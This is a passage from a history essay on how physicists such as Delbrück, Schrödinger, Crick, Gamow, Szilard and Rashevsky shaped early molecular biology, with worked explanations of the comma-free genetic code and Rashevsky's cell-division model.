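Without Delbrück, much of this would probably still have happened within a few years. According to the paper, Burnet had come nearest to proving the mutation hypothesis, in 1929, and Luria thought of the decisive test himself. A variance hundreds of times the mean would have impressed people even without a full theory. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum, who did not belong to the group, showed in 1946 that bacteria exchange and recombine genes, which would have established bacterial genetics by another route. Avery had identified DNA as the substance that transfers inherited traits between bacteria in 1944. Luria and Hershey were both working on phages before they met Delbrück.

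Besides doing experiments, Delbrück got researchers to agree on which phages to study, set up the phage course, and built a circle in which people in several countries shared unfinished results. No rival had tried to do this. In 1937 phage research was scattered, and its ablest workers kept dying or leaving. Without his efforts, it might have stayed that way for some time, and far fewer people might have paid attention to Hershey and Chase's work.

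Physics seems to have lost little when Delbrück left. He had been the theoretical adviser to Hahn and Meitner while they were bombarding uranium with neutrons. The uranium nuclei were splitting in two, but he explained the puzzling products as variants of elements heavier than uranium. He later called this "immensely stupid" of him, though nobody else recognized the splitting until the year after he left.

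### A second attempt with a fungus

Around 1950 Delbrück decided that capable people would carry on phage research, and he turned to how living things sense the world and respond to it. This allows an unusual comparison, because the same person made a second attempt with the same methods.

He looked for another simple organism. In 1940 the microbiologist C. B. van Niel had told him about bacteria that could detect a 10% difference in brightness whether the light was very dim or a billion times brighter. Delbrück thought anything that worked over such a range must rest on a simple, general mechanism. The observation turned out to be wrong, and the true range was about a hundredfold. He settled on *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks bend towards light. It does respond over a range of about ten billion to one. He ran eight summer workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, which drew more than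 100 people, mostly physicists, but nobody from the phage group followed him.

Delbrück worked on the fungus *Phycomyces* until his death in 1981. The model he published with Werner Reichardt of how it adapts to light influenced research on other senses, and his last experiments indicated which kind of molecule absorbs light. But the basic mechanism remained unknown, and in 1978 he could not say whether the fungus used one simple principle or a collection of tricks that evolution had added one by one. Hayes notes that research on other sensory systems had not produced a breakthrough either, so the question may have been too hard for its time.

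*Phycomyces* was also a worse choice of organism than phages had been. Its sexual cycle takes months, while a phage multiplies in half an hour, and at first geneticists had no good way of crossing strains. According to a colleague whom Hayes cites, the group might have progressed faster if it had spent its early years on the fungus's genetics and biochemistry. Instead it studied how the fungus responded, and produced many models with little experimental evidence.

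## Physicists in molecular biology beyond the phage group

In 1936, breeding experiments could show where a gene lay on a chromosome, but not how it copied itself. The geneticist Hermann Muller wrote that year that "the physicist, as well as the chemist, must step in," an appeal quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*. Several physicists besides Delbrück did. By the early 1960s biologists knew that genes consist of DNA, how its two strands fit together, and roughly how a cell uses it to build proteins. Scientists and historians still disagree about how much of this work physicists did, partly because they disagree about who counts as a physicist.

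### Warren Weaver's money

The Rockefeller Foundation, a New York philanthropy, was already paying for such moves when Muller wrote. From 1932 the mathematician Warren Weaver directed its work in the natural sciences. The foundation had supported physics and chemistry for more than a decade, and according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, its new programme was meant to apply their better-developed tools to unanswered questions about life. In 1938 Weaver called the result "molecular biology".

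The programme paid for X-ray crystallography, radioactive isotopes and ultracentrifuges, which measure the size of large molecules by spinning a solution fast enough to make them settle. In 1938 it gave the chemist Linus Pauling grants to study the structure of haemoglobin, according to History of Information's *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"*. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from the science policy centre CSPO, names the foundation as the main early funder of the Cambridge laboratory where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Kay puts the programme's US spending between 1932 and 1959 at about $25 million.

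Weaver never did an experiment in biology, but he probably influenced which problems biologists worked on more than most experimenters did. His programme offered grants to biologists who wanted to measure large molecules, and fellowships, like Delbrück's, to young physicists who wanted to leave physics. Ben-David and Collins attributed Wundt's move to the jobs available, and in this case a patron was creating the jobs. Weaver also funded chemists and geneticists, so the programme's success was not due to physicists alone.

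### Schrödinger's book

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, gave three public lectures titled "What Is Life?" in Dublin in February 1943. About 400 people came, including the Irish head of government. The lectures became a book of 91 small pages in December 1944.

Its argument, as reconstructed in Nicholson's *What Is Life? Revisited* (2025), starts from the puzzle of how genes can be extremely reliable when they are so small. Order in physics usually comes from large numbers of atoms or molecules. A drop of dye spreads evenly through a glass of water because the random movements of its many molecules average out. A gene has perhaps a million atoms, which Schrödinger thought far too few for averaging to make it reliable. As an example of how reliable genes are, he gave the Habsburg family, whose protruding lower lip lasted for centuries.

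Schrödinger concluded, as Delbrück had in 1935, that chemical bonds keep the gene stable, and he compared it to a solid. But an ordinary crystal repeats one pattern and so cannot carry many instructions. He reasoned that the gene must therefore be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose parts do not repeat, containing a "code-script" for the organism's development. Even a small molecule could hold such a script. Morse code represents the whole alphabet with two signs, and a chain of only 100 units, each of four possible kinds, can take about 10<sup>60</sup> forms. Schrödinger also predicted that living matter would obey "other laws of physics" besides the known ones, describing how order in a molecule produces order in a body. He expected the progress to come from biochemistry and genetics.

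More than 100,000 people bought the book, and many founders of molecular biology said it had changed their lives. Watson had been interested in birds until he read it. Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick for work on DNA, had helped build the atomic bomb and was looking for something else to do. Seymour Benzer, a physicist who later mapped the inside of a gene, also credited the book, as did the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who added that great scientists are most worth hearing on subjects they know little about.

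These recollections come from people who succeeded, and who wrote them after becoming famous. Scientists in a new field also have reasons to claim famous founders. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* (2023) quotes a historian's suspicion that the field was "furnishing itself with such prestigious founders as Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger". The crystallographer Max Perutz reviewed a reprint of Schrödinger's book under the title *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science*, and complained that Schrödinger had jumped to the conclusion that existing physics could not account for life.

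Nicholson cites documents from the 1950s, which are better evidence than memoirs. Crick wrote to Schrödinger in August 1953, a few months after the double helix appeared, that the book had mattered. Jacques Monod, a French biologist by training, cited Schrödinger in lecture notes of 1958 for the idea that large molecules work by being stable and rigid. Monod had earlier explained the growth of bacteria statistically, so the notes suggest that the book changed how he thought as well as what he chose to study.

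If so, it also passed on a mistake. Nicholson argues that Schrödinger encouraged biologists to see the cell as clockwork and to neglect the random jostling of its molecules. Many proteins have since turned out to be soft, and some have no fixed shape. Schrödinger had a motive for preferring clockwork, since he disliked the role of chance in the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics and, on Nicholson's reading, hoped to find a refuge from it in living matter. He was 55 when he gave the lectures and never moved into biology, spending much of his later career trying unsuccessfully to unify gravitation with electromagnetism.

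### Four who moved

Crick, Wilkins, Benzer and Leo Szilard did migrate, and only Szilard was a senior researcher at the time.

| Physicist | Age and year of move | Standing in physics | Main contribution to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | 49, in 1947 | Conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped design the first reactor | A device for growing bacteria at a constant rate |
| Francis Crick | 31, in 1947 | No doctorate; had designed naval mines during the war | The double helix, with Watson; theory of how cells make proteins |
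| Maurice Wilkins | 29, in 1946 | A doctorate and a junior post on the bomb project | X-ray photographs of DNA |
| Seymour Benzer | 27, in 1949 | A recent doctorate on semiconductors | A map of the inside of a gene |

Szilard took Delbrück's phage course and set up a laboratory in Chicago with the chemist Aaron Novick. They built the chemostat, which drips fresh nutrients into a culture of bacteria while an overflow removes liquid at the same rate. If the bacteria grow faster than they wash out, they use up the scarcest nutrient and slow down; if they grow more slowly, the nutrient builds up and they speed up. Growth settles at the rate of washout, so the experimenter can set the growth rate by adjusting the drip. Novick and Szilard used the chemostat to measure mutation and found that, over a range of growth rates, the bacteria mutated at a constant rate per hour, not per division as most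 people assumed.

This was a physicist's instrument and a good one, but Monod published the same idea independently in 1950. Szilard may have contributed more through conversation. Monod credited him with suggesting that a cell might switch on a gene by removing something that blocks it, which proved right for the case Monod was studying. Szilard is not known for any discovery in biology comparable to the nuclear chain reaction.

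Benzer did the most to change the standards of the field he joined. Geneticists had pictured genes as beads on a string, and assumed that two parents' genetic material is exchanged only between beads, not within them. Holmes's *Reconceiving the Gene* describes how Benzer mapped one small region of the phage T4, called rII, between 1954 and 1961. Phages with a mutation in this region grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another, K12. Benzer infected the first strain with two different mutants at once and spread their offspring on K12. Only offspring that had combined the undamaged parts of both parents into a working copy could grow there. The rarer these offspring were, the closer together the two mutations lay.

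The method was very sensitive because the mutants grew on K12 less than a hundred-millionth as well as on the other strain. *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology* (Losick, 2025) explains that Benzer found that the frequency of these exchanges never fell below a certain value, though he could have detected far lower ones. The genetic material therefore comes in discrete units, which were about the size of single bases in DNA. Benzer's phage, T4, was one of the seven in Delbrück's treaty. But the method relied on K12's resistance to the mutants, which comes from a dormant phage it carries, and Delbrück had long refused to believe that dormant phages existed.

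Crick called himself "in origin, a physicist" in his lecture *The Genetic Code*. He learned most of the physics he used on DNA after moving into biology, in a Cambridge group that was already taking X-ray photographs of proteins. In 1952 he helped work out, by ordinary crystallography, what pattern a helix should produce in such a photograph, so he knew what to look for.

### What the insiders did

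In 1941 the geneticist George Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum gave the first clear account of what genes do. They irradiated the spores of a bread mould and grew each on a rich medium, then moved samples to a minimal one containing only sugar, salts and one vitamin. A few strains stopped growing. Beadle and Tatum added one substance at a time to find which one each strain could no longer make, and crosses showed that a change in a single gene was responsible. They concluded that a gene controls a chemical step, normally by controlling an enzyme. Beadle had worked on the problem in fruit flies for years before switching to an organism in which he could answer his question, and the switch showed as much taste as Delbrück's choice of phages.

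Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, who identified DNA as the substance that transforms pneumococci, were all physicians. Avery was 66 when their paper came out in 1944. Their extract still transformed bacteria after treatment with enzymes that destroy protein or RNA, but not after treatment with preparations that destroy DNA. The phage group paid little attention, but geneticists had been interested in transformation before the paper appeared. In 1941 Theodosius Dobzhansky had described transformation as a specific mutation produced by a specific treatment, something geneticists had tried and failed to achieve in higher organisms.

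Chargaff did pay attention and switched his laboratory to studying nucleic acids. Chemists had supposed that DNA contained equal amounts of its four bases, adenine, thymine, guanine and cytosine (A, T, G and C). By 1950 Chargaff had shown that the proportions differ between species, but that there is always roughly as much A as T, and as much G as C. The double helix explains this, because A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and G with C.

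The biochemist Seymour Cohen (1975) recounted the race to find the structure of DNA with some irritation in *The Origins of Molecular Biology*, a review of a history by Robert Olby. Wilkins's laboratory in London, Watson and Crick's in Cambridge, and Pauling's in California were competing, and Cohen pointed out that for two years all three either did not know of Chargaff's ratios or ignored them. Watson and Crick tried one wrong structure after another. Once they took the ratios seriously and learned some elementary chemistry of the bases, they found the right one in about three weeks. Even after sending off their paper, according to Cohen, Watson was still asking a biochemist he met in Paris to reassure him that the paired bases occurred in equal amounts.

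Crick and Watson's neglect of the chemical literature resembles Delbrück's, although only Crick had trained in physics. But Chargaff had the base ratios for years and did not find the structure. Cohen replied that nobody should expect to derive a helix from base composition. Finding the structure also required X-ray photographs and model-building.

In crystallography, it is hard to separate physicists from insiders. William Astbury, who took early X-ray photographs of DNA at Leeds, and J. D. Bernal, who took them of proteins at Cambridge, had both learned the technique from the physicist William Bragg. Perutz, who began work on haemoglobin in 1937 and took more than twenty years to solve its structure, was a chemist. So was Rosalind Franklin, whose photographs and measurements in London gave Watson and Crick much of their evidence. The double helix can be credited to physics if all crystallography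 counts as physics, but only Crick and Wilkins qualify if the credit is limited to people who had trained as physicists. With three laboratories working on the structure and the base ratios already published, somebody would probably have found it within a few years anyway.

### A code with exactly twenty words

The genetic code is a cleaner test of what theorists add, because for eight years almost nobody else worked on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, but DNA has only four bases. The problem was to explain how the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids.

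George Gamow, a Russian-born physicist who had helped develop the Big Bang theory, read about the double helix in June 1953 and was soon asking how DNA specifies proteins. *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* (Stegmann, 2015) quotes a letter to Pauling in which Gamow compared DNA to a long number in a four-digit system and a protein to a long word in a 20-letter alphabet. Stated this way, the question no longer depended on the chemistry of the cell. Gamow's list of amino acids was partly wrong, and Watson and Crick drew up the correct twenty in reply. In 1955 Crick told others working on the code that without Gamow "the whole problem would have been neglected".

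Gamow's answer was the diamond code, in which he proposed that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped hollows in the double helix. Each hollow has a base above it, a base below it and a matched pair at its sides. With four possible bases at the top, four at the bottom and four possible matched pairs (AT, TA, GC and CG), there are 64 possible diamonds. Gamow assumed that swapping left with right, or top with bottom, did not change which amino acid fit. That leaves two kinds of matched pair and ten combinations of top and bottom bases, which makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of diamond.

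The code failed quickly. Neighbouring diamonds share bases, so changing one base should alter at least two amino acids in a row. But sheep insulin differs from that of another mammal at a single position, as Roth relates in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*. The shared bases also rule out some amino acid sequences that biochemists had already found in proteins. The biologist Sydney Brenner then showed that no code in which neighbouring triplets share two bases could work. In such a code, only four triplets can follow any given triplet, so an amino acid that is followed by nine different amino acids needs at least three triplets of its own. Brenner worked through the known protein sequences by hand and found that they would require at least 70 triplets, but only 64 exist.

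Gamow had meanwhile founded the RNA Tie Club, which had twenty members, one for each amino acid, and a club tie with a helix on it. The club never held a formal meeting, but its members circulated speculative notes. One of these was *Comma-less Codes*, written in May 1956 by Crick and two theoretical chemists, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel.

Crick and colleagues supposed that each amino acid corresponds to three bases in a row and that the triplets do not overlap. But nothing in the chain marks where a triplet begins. The sequence ACGUCA (RNA has the base U where DNA has T) could be read as ACG followed by UCA, or from one base later, starting with CGU. Crick and colleagues therefore proposed that only some triplets stand for an amino acid, chosen so that every reading from the wrong place produces nonsense. Such a code needs no commas between triplets. How many meaningful triplets can it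 have?

1. *Triplets of one repeated base are impossible.* If AAA were a word, then AAAAAA would be two words in a row, and a reader could also find AAA by starting at the second or third base. Excluding AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU leaves 64 − 4 = 60 triplets.

2. *The other 60 fall into groups of three.* The members of a group turn into one another when the first base moves to the end, as AGU becomes GUA and then UAG.

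3. *Each group can supply only one word.* If AGU is a word, then AGUAGU must be a legal sequence. It contains GUA and UAG in the wrong positions, so both must be nonsense.

The code therefore has at most

(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

words. The argument shows only that there cannot be more than twenty. For codes with two-letter words the same reasoning gives a limit of (16 − 4) / 2 = 6, and the best possible code has only five. For triplets, however, Crick and colleagues found a code that reaches the limit.

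One way to build the code is to put the bases in the order A, C, G, U and accept a triplet only if its middle base comes later in the order than the first and no earlier than the third. With C in the middle, there is one choice for the first base and two for the third, which makes 2 words. G in the middle gives 2 × 3 = 6 and U gives 3 × 4 = 12, for a total of 20. The rule excludes any triplet read from the wrong starting point. If a reader starts one base late, the middle base of the triplet comes no later in the order than the first. If the reader starts two bases late, the third base comes later in the order than the middle one.

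Decades later, in an interview for Web of Stories, Brenner called it "a very brilliant theory". Mathematicians generalised it, and Delbrück joined two of them in a paper on such codes. The club note ended with the remark that the idea might conceivably have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". The published version of 1957 described the assumptions as too precarious to inspire much confidence on theoretical grounds alone, and called for experiments.

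Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, two little-known biochemists at the National Institutes of Health near Washington who did not belong to the club, did the experiment in 1961. They broke open *E. coli* cells to obtain an extract that could still make protein and added an artificial RNA that contained only U. They tested the amino acids and found that the extract built a chain only from phenylalanine. UUU therefore means phenylalanine, although it was one of the triplets excluded as meaningless in the first step of the proof. By 1966 biochemists knew the meaning of all 64 triplets. Sixty-one stand for an amino acid and three mean "stop", whereas the comma-free code would have had 44 meaningless triplets.

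Crick and colleagues got the mathematics right but chose the wrong thing to explain. *Comma-less Codes* itself mentions the simpler possibility that the cell starts at one end and fills each position in turn, which is essentially what happens. With no evidence either way, they pursued the other possibility, which led to a theorem.

The number 20 also impressed people more than it should have. Stegmann lists sixteen different codes that scientists proposed between 1953 and 1958, including one by Szilard and one by the physicist Edward Teller, and all of them were wrong. In another of Gamow's codes, the order of the bases in a triplet didn't matter. Four combinations then have three bases the same, twelve have two the same, and four have none the same, which again makes 20. When several clever people are looking for arguments that end in 20, finding one is weak evidence that the code behind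 it is right. In the real code, some amino acids have six triplets and some only one, and no known formula requires there to be twenty amino acids. Crick later called the code a "frozen accident", and Brian Hayes remarks in *Ode to the Code* that people have always resisted the idea that something so important could be so arbitrary.

Roth says that the comma-free code dominated thinking for years and that researchers looked for evidence to fit it. It is harder to show that the code delayed anyone, because Nirenberg and Matthaei needed an extract that could make protein outside the cell, and biochemists had been developing such extracts since the early 1950s without help from the theorists.

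### Adaptors and triplets

Crick had done much better the year before the comma-free note. In *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (1955), another paper for the club, he objected that hollows in DNA had the wrong chemistry to hold amino acids. "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces to distinguish valine from leucine and isoleucine?" he asked. A nucleic acid offers little except a pattern of places where hydrogen bonds can form. He therefore proposed that each amino acid first joins a small adaptor molecule, probably made of RNA, which can recognise such a pattern. There would be about twenty kinds of adaptor, and twenty enzymes to attach the amino acids to them.

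All this was essentially correct. The adaptors exist, and biologists call them transfer RNA. But *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) shows that the prediction made little difference. Watson wrote back that he disliked adaptors. When Crick presented the idea in London in 1956, biochemists told him, as Brenner recalled 58 years later, that they would already have found twenty such enzymes if they existed. Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were finding them in Boston at the time. They separated the parts of a rat-liver extract to see which were needed to make protein, and found both the enzymes and transfer RNA without having heard of Crick's theory.

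In June 1956 Crick and Zamecnik spoke at the same conference in New Hampshire. Zamecnik left before Crick's talk, and Crick either missed Zamecnik's or did not see its relevance. When Crick learned of transfer RNA in 1957, he hesitated to call it the adaptor he had predicted because it was larger than he had imagined. His prediction was the best by a former physicist in this field, but it saved the experimenters no time. It did give them a reason why transfer RNA, which they had not been looking for, should exist.

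The triplet experiment of 1961 had a stronger effect. Crick did many of the experiments himself, with Leslie Barnett, Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin, using Benzer's rII region. They used a chemical that adds or removes DNA bases. If a cell reads DNA in groups of fixed length from a starting point, one extra base shifts every later group and garbles the rest of the message. Removing a base further on corrects the shift, so only the stretch between the two changes is garbled. Crick and his colleagues called one kind of mutation plus and the other minus. A plus and a minus together often gave a working phage. Two mutations of the same kind did not, but three did. The obvious explanation is that three extra bases make one whole extra group, so each group has three bases.

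Losick shows that the most famous part of the proof was weaker than it looked. In 1987 other researchers sequenced some of the mutants. The minus mutation FC1 turned out to be an insertion of two bases, and the two minuses combined with it in one triple mutant were deletions of one base each. The total change was 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which would restore the reading for groups of any length. The evidence for three comes from another mutant, which combines FC1 with a plus mutation that adds one base. Its total change is 2 + 1 = 3, and the phage worked, so three bases must make up a whole number of groups. Taken together, the results of Crick and his colleagues did support their conclusion, but not for the reason textbooks usually give.

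With this experiment Crick also helped to refute his own comma-free code, an elegant theory in which every triplet read out of step is nonsense. If the theory were right, the stretch between a plus and a later minus would be unreadable. Many phages with such a pair worked, so most triplets must stand for an amino acid.

Crick based the adaptor hypothesis on a fact about the chemistry of nucleic acids, and the triplet experiment could have come out differently, whereas the comma-free code started from the known number of amino acids. But this difference was harder to see in 1956, when Crick had proposed both theories and had direct evidence for neither.

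### The historians' dispute

Participants and their admirers wrote most of the first histories, and they gave physicists a leading role. Donald Fleming's 1968 essay on émigré physicists and the biological revolution credited them with wanting to settle the largest questions, which most biologists had left alone. Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, called Schrödinger's book "a kind of Uncle Tom's Cabin of the revolution in biology". In this account, physicists mainly brought confidence that heredity had a simple explanation and that they could find it.

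John Kendrew, who had solved the structure of the protein myoglobin by X-ray crystallography, objected in Scientific American in 1967 that the phage group's memorial volume covered only one of molecular biology's two schools. Delbrück's school wanted to know how genes carry information, while the other, mostly British, had been working out the shapes of large molecules since the 1930s. Watson brought the first school's question to a laboratory of the second, which led to the discovery of the double helix.

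Cohen wanted a third group, the biochemists, to be recognized. He thought Schrödinger's book had contributed little even to early phage research, and that Avery's discovery was as important as the double helix. He believed the biochemistry of phages had prepared biologists to accept DNA as the genetic material. Cohen was defending his own work, since he had done some of that biochemistry, but his complaint that the base ratios had been neglected does not depend on anyone's loyalties. The official view in Britain was different. Olby (1990) reports in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that an expert group in 1968 credited the new science to advances in physics, chemistry and mathematics, not in biology.

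Later historians asked what people gained by making such a claim. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, described a "cognitive and political synergy", in which physics supplied authority as well as ideas. After the war physicists had more prestige than any other scientists, and biologists could gain some of it by adopting their language and attitudes. Abir-Am, in *The politics of macromolecules*, treated the quarrel between biochemists and molecular biologists as a contest over who had the authority to speak for a new science, as well as a debate about the size of molecules. If this is right, some of the physicists' reputation resulted from the field's success rather than contributing to it.

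Kay shifted attention from the scientists to their patrons, arguing that leading researchers and the Rockefeller Foundation deliberately steered biology towards a shared vision of science and society. In the early 1980s, Abir-Am had questioned whether Weaver's policy helped the new discipline as much as its admirers believed, and four other scholars published replies. Their disagreement is hard to settle from the grants alone because Weaver funded crystallographers, chemists, geneticists and Delbrück at the same time, and no comparable foundation left the physicists out.

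## Why biologists ignored Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics

Nicolas Rashevsky (1899–1972) was a theoretical physicist who turned to biology in the late 1920s, a few years before Delbrück. Like Delbrück, he had Warren Weaver's support at the Rockefeller Foundation. At the University of Chicago he tried to build a mathematical biology modelled on mathematical physics, in which general principles would explain how cells divide, how nerves fire and eventually how societies behave. He published more than 500 articles and seven books. Biologists listened to him in the 1930s, but most found little they could use.

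### From droplets to cells

Rashevsky took his doctorate in Kiev in 1919, reportedly fought on the losing side in the Russian civil war, and reached the United States in 1924. His early papers were on relativity, electrodynamics and quantum mechanics. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, finds that he never got far into any of these subjects and usually drew conclusions about the equations rather than the physical system. Like Delbrück, he was not a senior physicist when he left the field.

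Rashevsky did industrial research for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, which led him to study colloids, mixtures in which tiny particles or droplets of one substance hang suspended in another. Under some conditions a droplet grows and then splits. Rashevsky later told his student Robert Rosen that he had met a biologist at a social occasion and asked whether living cells divided in the same way. The biologist answered that nobody knew how cells divided, and that nobody could know, because this was biology, which Rashevsky took as a challenge.

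The physiologist Ralph Lillie also likened the cell to a suspended drop of oil and connected its division with changes in surface tension. He then put sea urchin eggs into diluted seawater, cyanide and salt solutions, and counted how many burst at different stages of the cell cycle. Rashevsky often cited Lillie's work, but his own papers described only idealised cells.

### Why a sphere should split in two

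The model begins with a spherical drop of radius *r* in a liquid that contains a food substance. Food crosses the surface, and a reaction inside turns it into more of the drop. Let *n*<sub>0</sub> be the concentration of food outside and *n* the concentration inside, and let the constants *h* and *q* stand for how easily food gets in and how fast the drop converts it. Food then enters at the rate

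4π*r*<sup>2</sup>*h*(*n*<sub>0</sub> − *n*)

and the drop uses it up at the rate

(4/3)π*r*<sup>3</sup>*qn*.

When the two rates balance,

*n* = *n*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *qr*/3*h*).

The concentration inside falls as the drop grows, because doubling the radius multiplies the surface that takes in food by four but the volume that needs it by eight.

A growing drop does not divide on its own. Surface tension pulls it into a sphere, the shape with the least surface for its volume, and two drops of half the volume have about 26% more surface than the original. Dividing therefore takes another force, which Rashevsky proposed came from diffusion. He argued that when a substance is more concentrated in one part of a cell than in another, its movement exerts forces on the surrounding material. If the cell makes the substance and it leaks out, these forces push outwards.

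A simplified case shows why size should matter. Suppose that every part of the cell makes a waste product at the same rate *p* per unit of volume, that the waste spreads with diffusion coefficient *D*, and that the force on each bit of the cell is *k* times the local concentration gradient. At a distance *x* from the centre the gradient is *px*/3*D*, so the force grows with distance. The energy it can supply is proportional to the volume (*r*<sup>3</sup>), the force (*r*) and the distance over which the force acts (*r*), which makes *r*<sup>5</sup>. The energy of a surface with tension *γ* grows only as *r*<sup>2</sup>. Leaving out numerical factors, the two are equal when

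(*kp*/*D*)*r*<sup>5</sup> = *γr*<sup>2</sup>, or *r* = (*γD*/*kp*)<sup>1/3</sup>.

If something slightly distorts a cell smaller than the critical size, surface tension restores the sphere. In a larger cell, the distortion grows until the cell splits. Rashevsky presented the same two outcomes in more general terms at a congress in Copenhagen in 1936, with conditions that also involved the permeability of the cell's surface. He wanted to calculate the critical size from measurable quantities.

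Such a theory could have made predictions. In the simplified case, a cell that makes waste eight times as fast should divide at half the radius. But the radius also depends on *k*, the strength of the diffusion force, and nobody had shown that a force of the required strength exists in cells. The model also treats the cell as uniform and leaves out the chromosomes, which a real cell copies and sorts before it divides. Biologists have since found that animal cells pinch themselves in two with a tightening ring of protein filaments, so Rashevsky's mechanism was wrong.

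### What the biologists objected to

Rashevsky presented the theory in July 1934 at Cold Spring Harbor, where Delbrück later ran his phage course. The month-long meeting welcomed physical scientists. William Astbury spoke on X-ray studies of proteins and the chemist Harold Urey on heavy hydrogen, according to the contents of *Aspects of Growth* (1934), a volume of the Cold Spring Harbor Symposia on Quantitative Biology. Rashevsky opens his paper, *Physico-Mathematical Aspects of Cellular Multiplication and Development* (1934), by praising the micromanipulator and other new devices for measuring cells, then complains that the ultimate causes of cell multiplication remain as obscure as ever.

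The geneticist Charles Davenport objected that most cells are not spheres. Rashevsky replied that anyone who understood mathematical science would study the simple case first. At the same meeting E. B. Wilson, a mathematician who had turned to statistics, warned that science need not be mathematical and that mathematics does not make a subject scientific. *Intellectual Pursuits of Nicolas Rashevsky* (Shmailov, 2016), the first detailed biography, presents the discussion as marking a divide between experimenters and those who thought biology could become mathematical.

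Davenport's objection, taken alone, was unfair. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who founded the mathematical theory of evolution in these years, also began with cases that do not occur in nature, such as very large populations that mate at random. Abraham points out that they then derived consequences others could test in natural populations. Rashevsky promised to add the complications later, but he also denied that he had to provide a test. In 1934 he wrote that asking the new science for quick experimental confirmation was like asking for a royal road to geometry. Two years later he said that its interest lay partly in "its internal logical consistency and beauty".

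Physiologists had used calculus for decades, especially to study nerves, so fear of equations does not fully explain why biologists ignored Rashevsky. In his theory of nerves, an electric current changes the concentrations of an exciting substance and an inhibiting one, and the nerve fires when the ratio of exciting to inhibiting substance passes a threshold. Rashevsky acknowledged that his formula for how long a current of a given strength must last to fire the nerve was the same as one that another researcher, Henry Blair, had published in 1932. The physiologist A. V. Hill proposed a similar theory in 1936. Bernard Katz compared Rashevsky's and Hill's theories in 1939 and saw little fundamental difference, except that Hill had tested his predictions extensively by experiment. At Cold Spring Harbor in 1936, Harry Grundfest pointed out that a constant in Rashevsky's formula for the speed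 of a nerve impulse could be measured, but that its value varied with the stimulus and the set-up.

The most damaging criticism came in a private letter from the Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, to whom Weaver had sent some of Rashevsky's papers in 1936. Linderstrøm-Lang used mathematics in his own field and had no objection to it in biology. He noticed that Rashevsky's derivations repeatedly required a choice between several possible assumptions. Sometimes Rashevsky chose one because of a biological fact, and sometimes because it made the mathematics simplest. As the calculation went on, the choices became more frequent and he seemed to choose for simplicity more often. Linderstrøm-Lang also found the derivation of the extra force in the droplet vague. If he was right, the conclusions depended more on which equations Rashevsky could solve than on what cells are like. Rashevsky defended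 himself in a reply, but a second referee, the chemist J. W. Williams, read both letters and thought the criticisms entirely valid.

In *Developing Students' Reflections about the Function and Status of Mathematical Modeling*, Kjeldsen and Blomhøj (2013) used the dispute over cell division to show science students that different scientific cultures value models differently. This difference describes Davenport's exchange with Rashevsky well, but it doesn't explain the criticism from Linderstrøm-Lang, who shared Rashevsky's culture and still thought the work was poorly done.

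The charge that Rashevsky ignored evidence became less fair with time. His paper on nerves had already compared some calculated values with measurements. *The mechanism of cell division* (Rashevsky, 1939) generalised his method and corrected it on some points, and his 1940 book contained more data. In 1943, fifteen years after he began publishing on cell division, two researchers published measurements of how fast dividing sea urchin eggs elongate and constrict, as a test of the theory.

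### Fifteen years of grants and a collapse

Westinghouse laid Rashevsky off in March 1934, and the next month he went to Chicago on a one-year fellowship from a Rockefeller board. W. J. V. Osterhout, a physiologist at the Rockefeller Institute, soon warned Weaver that Rashevsky was "so ignorant of biology that he falls into frequent error". Osterhout still favoured supporting him, on condition that he worked with a competent biologist who understood what he was trying to do, but nobody seems to have enforced this condition.

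In 1935 Rashevsky became an assistant professor, and Rockefeller money paid his whole salary for the first year and part of it for the next two. He worked briefly in the physiology department under Anton Carlson, a strict experimentalist. The story goes that Carlson walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk, a chair and a man with a pencil, and asked where his apparatus was. "What apparatus?" Rashevsky answered. "I am a mathematical biologist." Carlson sent him back to the psychology department.

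The foundation gave $2,000 towards his first book in 1936, and in 1949 it agreed to $7,500 over three years if Chicago found the same amount elsewhere. In 1950 Weaver guessed that, of twenty well-informed scientists, five would have no use for the work and fifteen would want it to continue, though only five of those fifteen would be confident of success. He thought biologists might start to pay serious attention in another five or ten years. But he regarded the foundation's job as paying for the early, adventurous stages of research, and in 1951 he told Rashevsky not to expect more. Rashevsky accepted this and then asked whether the mathematics of social behaviour, being newer, might still count as adventurous.

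The worst damage came from the university, which cut Rashevsky's budget drastically around the end of 1954. Two grants from the National Institutes of Health were also not renewed, and his group, the Committee on Mathematical Biology, fell from seven full-time members to three. The dean denied that the cuts were excessive. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller thought their most likely cause was the discovery of the double helix. The dates fit, but Shmailov lists more immediate causes: a new administration, a large deficit and the anti-communist purges of the time. Two of Rashevsky's staff had refused to answer a congressional committee's questions. Rosen recalled that the university wanted them dismissed and that Rashevsky, who had fled the Bolsheviks, refused. Molecular biology may have made the group easier to cut, but this evidence doesn't show that the double helix prompted the decision.

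Government grants later revived the committee. Rashevsky resigned in 1964, seven months before he was due to retire, because the university had chosen his successor without consulting him. The university's president, George Beadle, the geneticist who had worked on the bread-mould experiments, asked him to stay.

### What the school produced

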